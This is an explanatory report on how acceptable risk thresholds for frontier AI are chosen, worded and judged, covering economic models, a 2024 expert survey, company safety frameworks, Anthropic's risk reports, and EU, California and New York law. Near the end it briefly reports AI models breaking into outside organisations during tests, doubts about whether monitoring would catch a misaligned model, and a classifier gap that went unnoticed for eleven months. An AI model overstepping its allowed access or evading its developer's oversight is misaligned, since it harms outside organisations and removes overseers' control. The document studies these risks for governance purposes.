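In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to human extinction. In his simplest model, AI raises everyone's consumption by 10% a year but has a fixed yearly chance of killing everyone. People can stop using AI at any time and keep the level of consumption they have reached. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a person's yearly consumption.

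Another year of AI is worth having if the 10% gain exceeds the yearly risk multiplied by the value of life. A year of life is initially worth six times yearly consumption, so the risk must be below 10% ÷ 6, or about 1.7% a year. If the risk is 2%, people should never use AI. If it is 1%, they should begin, but they have more to lose by dying as they grow richer, so they should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption.

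How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption is equally good, they should use it for 40 years. By then they would be about 55 times as rich and would have taken a 33% chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of two instead of one), they should stop after about four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have taken about a 4% chance of extinction.

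Jones also considers an AI that makes people live longer. If it halved the death rate, even people who cared little about extra consumption would accept a one-off extinction risk of roughly 25–30%. They would be risking years of life to gain more years, so their wealth would hardly affect the choice.

These limits are so high because the benefits in the model are enormous. They also assume that everyone shares in the growth and that extinction harms only people alive at the time. Counting future generations would make the acceptable risk far lower. The simple model also treats the yearly risk as fixed, so it excludes the option of developing AI more slowly and making it safer first. Jones's results are best read as the most risk that a selfish but well-informed person might accept if no safer AI were available.

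### Margins for irreversible harm

Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse, partly because a company can make up for a delay by releasing the model later but can't undo a disaster.

Suppose a model would bring $100 billion of benefit a year for ten years, but there is a 5% chance that it has a flaw that would cause a $10 trillion disaster. Releasing it now has an expected benefit of $1 trillion and an expected harm of $500 billion, so the release passes a simple cost-benefit test. But suppose another year of testing would find the flaw, if it exists, nine times out of ten, and the company would never release a model found to have it. The company would lose a year's benefit, and the chance of disaster would fall to 0.5%. Waiting would have an expected value of about $810 billion, compared with $500 billion for releasing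 now.

If the harm were reversible, waiting would be worth much less. A model that turned out to help with payment fraud could be withdrawn after the first losses, and those losses would be a kind of test.

If a company lowers its limit for this reason and also applies a safety buffer to the estimate, it should disclose both. Otherwise nobody can tell how cautious it is being, and a regulator might later relax one margin without realising the other exists.

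### Who should choose the number

A company that sets its own limit has a reason to set it too high. Suppose a release would earn its developer $10 billion, with no benefit to anyone else, but might cause a $10 trillion disaster. For society, the break-even probability of disaster is 0.1%. But a company worth $500 billion can't lose more than that, so its own break-even probability is 2%, twenty times as high.

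For this kind of reason, Abrahamsen and Aven (2012) argue that authorities should define the limits instead of industry. Koessler and colleagues agree that regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives, particularly when a company's activities can harm outsiders. Behrens and Özcan found that governments commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, and companies then have to show that their products are safe enough. They think AI still relies mainly on companies governing themselves.

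Regulators have a weaker claim to decide about risks that cross borders. An American regulator answers to about 4% of the people an engineered pandemic could kill. It may also be under pressure to keep American companies ahead of foreign ones, an incentive much like the companies' own. International agreement on the most severe risks would help, but governments are slow to reach it and would probably settle on a limit that the least cautious of them could accept.

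Public consultation can also make a limit more legitimate, and American nuclear regulators consulted the public on their safety goals. Members of the public can judge at least as well as engineers whether a blackout is worse than a fraud, or whether people who gain nothing from AI deserve extra protection. Most of them can't estimate the probability that a model helps somebody make a weapon, but that estimate is separate from the choice of tolerance. Touzet and colleagues likewise leave that choice to policymakers and democratic deliberation.

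Until governments set limits, developers have to decide what to release. A developer can make its own limit more credible by publishing a draft, inviting outside objections and explaining which ones it rejected. It should also commit to replacing its limit if a regulator sets a stricter one.

### What experts told GovAI, the OECD and Oxford

The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, run by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and Oxford in September and October 2024, asked experts about many of these choices. Of 379 people invited, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), with these average results:

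| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Panels of stakeholders should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies should set them together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone should set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set them | −1.43 |
| Expert opinion should be a basis for risk thresholds | 0.63 |
| Thresholds in other industries should be a basis | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis should be a basis | 0.59 |
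| The risks people accept in daily life should be a basis | −0.02 |

The experts were much surer about who should set a limit than about how to justify it. They slightly favoured using expert opinion to justify it, which Ehrhart and colleagues warn can look arbitrary when nothing else supports it. The experts also tended to agree that limits in other industries should be a basis for AI thresholds and that such limits may not apply to AI (0.82).

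Respondents wanted separate risk thresholds for different types of harm (average score 1.22) and supported the ALARP rule for the band between acceptable and unacceptable risk (0.90). They strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay within a threshold (1.44). The average score was 0.00 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically prevent a release.

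When asked whether capability thresholds should follow from risk thresholds, respondents from private companies averaged −0.08, compared with 0.70 for everyone else.

The survey shows what a particular group thought in late 2024, mostly people invited from the OECD's network of AI experts. It had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and people who doubted that they were may have been less likely to answer.

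### Proposals for AI and a way to combine the methods

Few people have published a numerical risk tolerance for AI and defended it. In 2025, Max Tegmark and three of his students at MIT proposed that developers calculate the probability of losing control of a very advanced AI, and named that probability after the physicist Arthur Compton. Compton had worked on the atomic bomb when some scientists feared that a test might ignite the atmosphere. According to a 1959 article by the writer Pearl Buck, he would have stopped the project if the chance of that had been more than about three in a million.

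At today's population, a three-in-a-million chance of extinction means 24,000 expected deaths. Compton's figure is also a poor precedent for consent, because a few people chose it in secret during a war. But Compton did set the limit before he had the result of the calculation, which is an advantage.

A developer could do better by starting with one method, writing each adjustment as a factor, and checking the result against the other methods. For the system with $100 billion of yearly benefit, the developer could start with the break-even probability of 1%. It might divide this by ten because most of the people at risk haven't agreed to the risk, and by ten again because the disaster would be irreversible, which would give a limit of 0.01% a year.

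At that limit, the disaster would add 1.25 × 10⁻⁸ to each person's yearly risk of death, which is below the figure derived from driving. But Ehrhart and colleagues recommend that regulators reject a railway project if accidents with *N* or more deaths would happen more often than 10⁻³/*N* a year. For a million deaths, that is 10⁻⁹ a year, so the developer's limit is 100,000 times looser. The developer would have to either argue that its system's benefits justify the difference or lower its limit. Either way, critics could see which factor they disagreed with.

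### What a written justification should contain

Outsiders can check how somebody chose a tolerance only if the justification includes:

- **The limit as a full sentence**, with its unit, period, baseline, and the systems and people it covers.
- **The result of each method**, including any that gave a stricter number, and the reasons for preferring the one chosen.
- **The source of any borrowed limit**, with its original wording, what it applied to, and whether it was a goal or a legal requirement.
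- **The benefits counted**, who estimated them, and which alternative they were compared with, such as a slower release or a less capable model.
- **The value placed on a death**, and whether future generations count.
- **Who gains and who bears the risk**, including the individual risk to the people most exposed.
- **Each adjustment as a separate factor**, for consent, aversion to large accidents, irreversibility and uncertainty.
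- **The rule for risks below the limit**, including how large a cost counts as grossly disproportionate.
- **The people who made the decision**, their financial interests, whom they consulted, and the objections they rejected.
- **The date of the next review**, and the kinds of evidence that would change the limit. A competitor's release or an estimate that came out too high should not be among them.

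## Judging the tolerances that developers and laws state

More people have to judge somebody else's risk tolerance than have to write one. Seven questions find most of the gaps in a published text:

1. Severity: how much harm counts, in deaths, dollars or a described event?
2. Probability: how likely may that harm be?
3. Period: does the limit apply per year, per release or over a model's lifetime?
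4. Scope: which models, uses and victims does it cover, and what baseline does it use?
5. Confidence: how sure must the company be that the risk is within the limit?
6. Justification: why this limit and not one ten times higher or lower?
7. Consequence: what must the company do if the risk is too high?

Most current texts fail the second question because they give no probability. Nobody can compare a risk estimate with such a text, however carefully it describes the harm.

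### How five developers word unacceptable harm

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July 2026. It covers catastrophic risks, which Anthropic describes as the most severe potential harms from AI, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic doesn't define the term by a number of deaths or dollars. It is more specific about new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, where it means events at least comparable to COVID-19. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that attackers "will not become significantly more likely" to cause such an event, but it doesn't say how large an increase would be significant.

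The wording for the other four developers comes from *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's assessment of twelve companies. These frameworks date from 2025, and companies revise them often, so newer versions may exist.

| Framework | Unacceptable harm | Probability of harm | What the company does if the risk is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | None | Delays development if it has a clear lead over competitors |
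| OpenAI, April 2025 | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions | None | Halts development at the "Critical" level of capability |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | "severe harm", undefined | None | Makes a mitigation plan or suspends deployment |
| Meta, July 2025 | Listed outcomes, such as "widespread economic damage" through large-scale fraud | None | Withholds the model or stops development |
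| xAI, August 2025 | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" | None | "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |

OpenAI and xAI answer the question about severity best because they give numbers, which also imply an exchange rate between lives and money. xAI treats $1 billion of damage as equivalent to 100 deaths, or $10 million per death, which is close to the $13.7 million the American government uses. OpenAI's figures are vaguer, but equating hundreds of billions of dollars with thousands of deaths or grave injuries implies roughly $100 million for each. An attack that caused $50 billion of damage and killed nobody would be far above xAI's threshold and well below OpenAI's.

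Scope has larger gaps. xAI's definition covers weapons of mass destruction and attacks on critical infrastructure, but xAI sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind describes levels of ability that would make a misaligned model dangerous, but adds that "we do not associate them with explicit risk acceptance criteria". (A misaligned model is one that pursues aims its developer didn't intend.)

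The baselines differ too, and Meta, OpenAI and Google each have a clause that lets a competitor's behaviour loosen the limit. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes Meta's clause in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Meta counts only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that nobody could already achieve with existing tools, including other companies' models. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. Google reserves the right to make its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopt them.

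### SaferAI's scores and what has changed since

SaferAI assessed the frameworks in December 2025 and revised the text in 2026. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria, including separate criteria for a tolerance stated in words, as a scenario with a probability, and as probability multiplied by severity.

Most companies stated some tolerance in words. Meta scored 75% on that criterion for listing the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area of risk. OpenAI and xAI scored at least 50%, and Google DeepMind scored 10%. No company scored above 10% for expressing its tolerance as a product of probability and severity. OpenAI got its 10% for defining severe harm in numbers, although SaferAI couldn't tell what probability of that harm OpenAI would accept. Meta got the same score for hoping that publication would encourage research on quantifying risk.

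Hardly any company described how it had chosen its tolerance. SaferAI looked for outside advice, public input and reasons for departing from industry norms, and gave almost every company zero on these criteria. Meta scored highest on setting a tolerance as a whole, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. Anthropic's framework had the best overall score, 34%, but was not in the top three for setting a tolerance.

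The scores measure whether a company has put a commitment in writing, so it could score well with a threshold that is far too high. The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' framework, which SaferAI's staff mostly wrote. A company that rejects explicit tolerances on principle will score badly on them, however carefully it works. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates that came third overall. But SaferAI published the quotations behind every score, so anybody can check that they contain no probability of harm.

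SaferAI's glossary gives an exceedance bound as its example of probability times severity, much as Campos and colleagues did. A company could therefore presumably get full marks for stating its tolerance as a "product" without limiting its expected loss.

Anthropic has changed the most since SaferAI's assessment, which scored version 2.2 of its policy. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures "that will keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic never said what level was acceptable, but according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had committed from the start to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

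Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic now says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the world may be less safe. It still promises to delay if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause.

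In return, Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Each report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, for every type of threat and overall, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The new policy therefore does better on the checklist for justification and worse for consequence. Anthropic also issued five versions of the policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so anyone checking whether it kept a promise has to find out which version applied at the time.

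### Limits on how a model behaves

xAI does publish two numerical limits, but they apply to its models' behaviour in tests. According to the Future of Life Institute, a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The institute lists both under the heading "Setting a Risk Tolerance".

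A limit on how a model behaves doesn't limit risk, because it leaves out how many people ask dangerous questions and what they can do with the answers. Suppose people ask a model 10,000 dangerous questions a year and it answers almost 500, which is just under 1 in 20 and so within xAI's limit. Those answers do little harm if they contain no more than a textbook does. But if the next version can explain why a particular experiment failed, the same number of answers could help somebody finish a weapon, even though the model is still within the limit.

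Such a limit can be useful as a key control indicator once a risk model shows what rate of harmful answers keeps the risk within a tolerance. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had not tied its rates to any threat scenario or particular safeguards. Without that link, nobody can tell whether a limit of 1 in 20 is strict or lax. The limit on dishonesty is even harder to interpret, since a model that lied in 49% of the tests would pass.

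xAI's framework also shows why the date of a limit matters. SaferAI notes that a draft contained specific capability thresholds, which xAI removed from the final version in August 2025. A month earlier, xAI had released Grok 4, whose results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The removal may have had another reason, but xAI would have had to explain it to rule out the obvious one.

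### What a verdict of "low" risk commits a developer to

When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, which describes the model and the tests they ran on it. In its system cards and risk reports, Anthropic rates the risk from misalignment in words. In October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic judged the risk that its models would contribute to a later catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic called the risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". It had also found errors in its training, monitoring and security processes, which it thought would be unacceptable for a more capable model.

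Anthropic still rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "very low" when it released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 repeated that rating for Fable 5 in July. By September, Anthropic rated the risk "low rather than very low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1, but still released the model. It explained that recent disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

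None of these verdicts includes a number, and people understand such words very differently. In the 1950s, the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues who had agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The disagreement can be far larger for rare events. Suppose a catastrophe that would kill a million people has a "low" probability. If one reader takes that to mean 1% and another takes it to mean 0.001%, the expected toll is 10,000 deaths for the first reader and ten for the second.

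Anthropic's reasoning comes close to a tolerance in the product form. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, quotes Anthropic's definition of risk as the total expected catastrophic harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Anthropic splits this into the probability that a form of misalignment occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the share of that harm that goes unprevented. Multiplying numbers for these three factors would give an expected loss, but Anthropic rates them in phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

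By those ratings the risk came out as "very low", and Anthropic raised it to "low" out of caution. Raising a verdict because the evidence has become weaker is sensible, but a single word then has to express both the size of the risk and how sure the company is about it. An outsider can't tell whether the models became more dangerous or Anthropic became less confident. A statement such as "our best estimate is still 0.01%, but we can now exclude only values above 1%" would separate the two. (Those figures are invented.)

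Mowshowitz accepts that "low" is probably fair for present models but finds several of the supporting arguments weak, including the claim that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a seriously misaligned model. He points out that Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins at outside organisations only when it reviewed old tests after the events at OpenAI.

Anthropic's verdict on known biological and chemical weapons also depended on a safeguard that nobody had checked well enough. The ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) reports that Anthropic retroactively made this verdict less favourable after discovering a gap in its classifiers, the filters that are supposed to block dangerous requests. The gap had gone unnoticed for eleven months, so the earlier verdict was already too favourable when Anthropic published it.

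The rules for risk reports in Anthropic's policy are mostly procedural and don't require any particular step when a verdict worsens. Anthropic has to keep its safeguards in line with what the report describes, or record the changes. It has to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the decision, and the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing. Anthropic must get an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if the models cross the threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information.

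These duties have some value, because without the reports outsiders wouldn't know about the eleven-month gap. But a "low" rating is no promise that the risk will stay low, or that Anthropic will stop if it becomes "moderate". Mowshowitz expects companies to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless. He would rather they kept to the threshold and accepted the consequences.

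### What the laws require

In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models by signing a code of practice. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Measure 4.1 of the code requires signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds for each systemic risk, justify them, and add safety margins for uncertainty and for safeguards that fail. The AI Act defines systemic risk by its effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights and similar matters, but it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and the code sets no maximum probability. Developers must estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, but they may do so in words and may define their thresholds by capabilities.

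The code is stronger on consequences. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it determines that the systemic risks are acceptable. The European Commission can fine companies that break the underlying rules up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the company defines "acceptable", so the Commission would mostly judge whether the company's reasons are good enough.

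California's SB 53 sets a severity floor. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident has to involve one of a few listed kinds of conduct, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The law requires the risk to be "material" but gives no probability threshold, so lawyers could disagree about whether a 0.1% chance of 50 deaths qualifies.

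California's floor determines which risks a developer must address in its published framework. It doesn't make 49 deaths acceptable or require a company to withhold a model that might kill 51. Anthropic uses its own definition of "catastrophic" in its scaling policy and addresses California's in a separate compliance document. If a model carried out a cyberattack that killed 60 people, the attack would fall under the compliance document but probably not the scaling policy.

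Large developers in California must follow the frameworks they publish, and each violation can cost up to $1 million. A company with $50 billion of yearly revenue earns that in about ten minutes. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The law also gives developers a reason to promise "appropriate" safeguards instead of, say, keeping risk below 0.1% a year, because the vaguer promise is almost impossible to break.

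The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. This came closer to a tolerance than anything in California's SB 53, because it banned releases above some level of risk, but a court would have had to decide what level was unreasonable. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure.

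The same check works for Illinois's SB 315 or any other state's legislation. A reader can look up the definition of the harm, note any figure for deaths or dollars, and see whether the likelihood is a number or an adjective.

### Why developers prefer capability thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the developers' reasons. The forum concedes that risk thresholds have the most direct link to harm in society but, like the doubters at the Paris summit, considers them very hard to apply to AI at present. It adds that AI's interactions with society are hard to model, and that setting a risk threshold requires many groups to debate values. The forum therefore calls capability thresholds an effective compromise between risk thresholds and compute thresholds.

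In its later report, the Frontier Model Forum adds that misuse matters more for AI than for aircraft, so the risk from AI depends on what attackers choose to do.

SaferAI argues that outsiders can't see when a company weakens a risk tolerance that it has left implicit. It also looked for evidence that each capability threshold, together with the safeguards it triggers, keeps the remaining risk within a tolerance. No company scored above 50%, and half scored 10% or less. Ziosi and colleagues similarly find that the industry's emerging safety practices often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it.

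The Frontier Model Forum's own account of how companies use capability thresholds weakens its case. After a model crosses a threshold, the company has to decide whether it can release the model with safeguards. The forum says this judgment combines the model's capabilities, the expected effectiveness of the safeguards and society's resilience, which are the main inputs to a risk estimate. So companies already estimate the risk, and then state the result in phrases such as "sufficiently minimize".

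A company can state how much risk it would accept before it can measure the risk well. That includes risks that the forum rightly says are still too hard to estimate, such as an engineered pandemic. The forum also writes that the final decision about acceptable risk requires public debate. A developer that published a provisional number would give the public something specific to debate.

### One threshold rewritten as a scenario bound

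Anthropic's threshold for new chemical and biological weapons is a good one to rewrite, because Anthropic answers several of the seven questions in its footnotes. The threshold covers a model that could replace the few hundred specialists whose scarce expertise is now the main obstacle to making such weapons. The attackers are a team with resources such as millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from leading universities. Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. The threshold also covers attackers who use stolen or modified models.

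Here is a version with a probability. Everything in bold is invented:

> "Anthropic's models, including stolen and modified copies, must not add more than **0.01 percentage points** to the probability that a well-funded team with recent PhD graduates **releases, during 2027,** a new chemical or biological weapon that **kills at least seven million people**, compared with a world that has only the AI models of 2023. Anthropic must be **at least 90% confident** of this, and **must withdraw the models if it is not**."

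The seven million is roughly the number of COVID-19 deaths that governments have reported. The World Health Organization estimated about twice as many for 2020 and 2021 alone, including deaths not recorded as COVID-19. Anthropic refers to "consequences", which could include economic damage, so a weapon that killed two million people and closed the world's ports for a year might count under its wording but not under a threshold of seven million deaths.

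The 90% replaces "a strong argument", which could mean almost any degree of confidence. Of the additions, the last clause departs furthest from the original, which Anthropic offers as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic's own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of use, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon, and share them with policymakers.

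The limit of 0.01 percentage points replaces the phrase "significantly more likely". If such an attack killed exactly seven million people, this limit would allow 700 expected deaths a year. The original wording is also compatible with a limit of one percentage point, which would allow 70,000.

"Significantly" could also refer to the relative increase. Suppose the yearly probability of the attack without newer AI models is 0.001%. A model that doubled it would add 0.001 percentage points, a tenth of what the rewritten bound allows, yet many people would say that the attack had become significantly more likely. If the probability were 0.5%, a model that added 0.02 percentage points would break the bound, although it would make the attack only 4% more likely. Anthropic would have to decide which of these two models it wants to stop.
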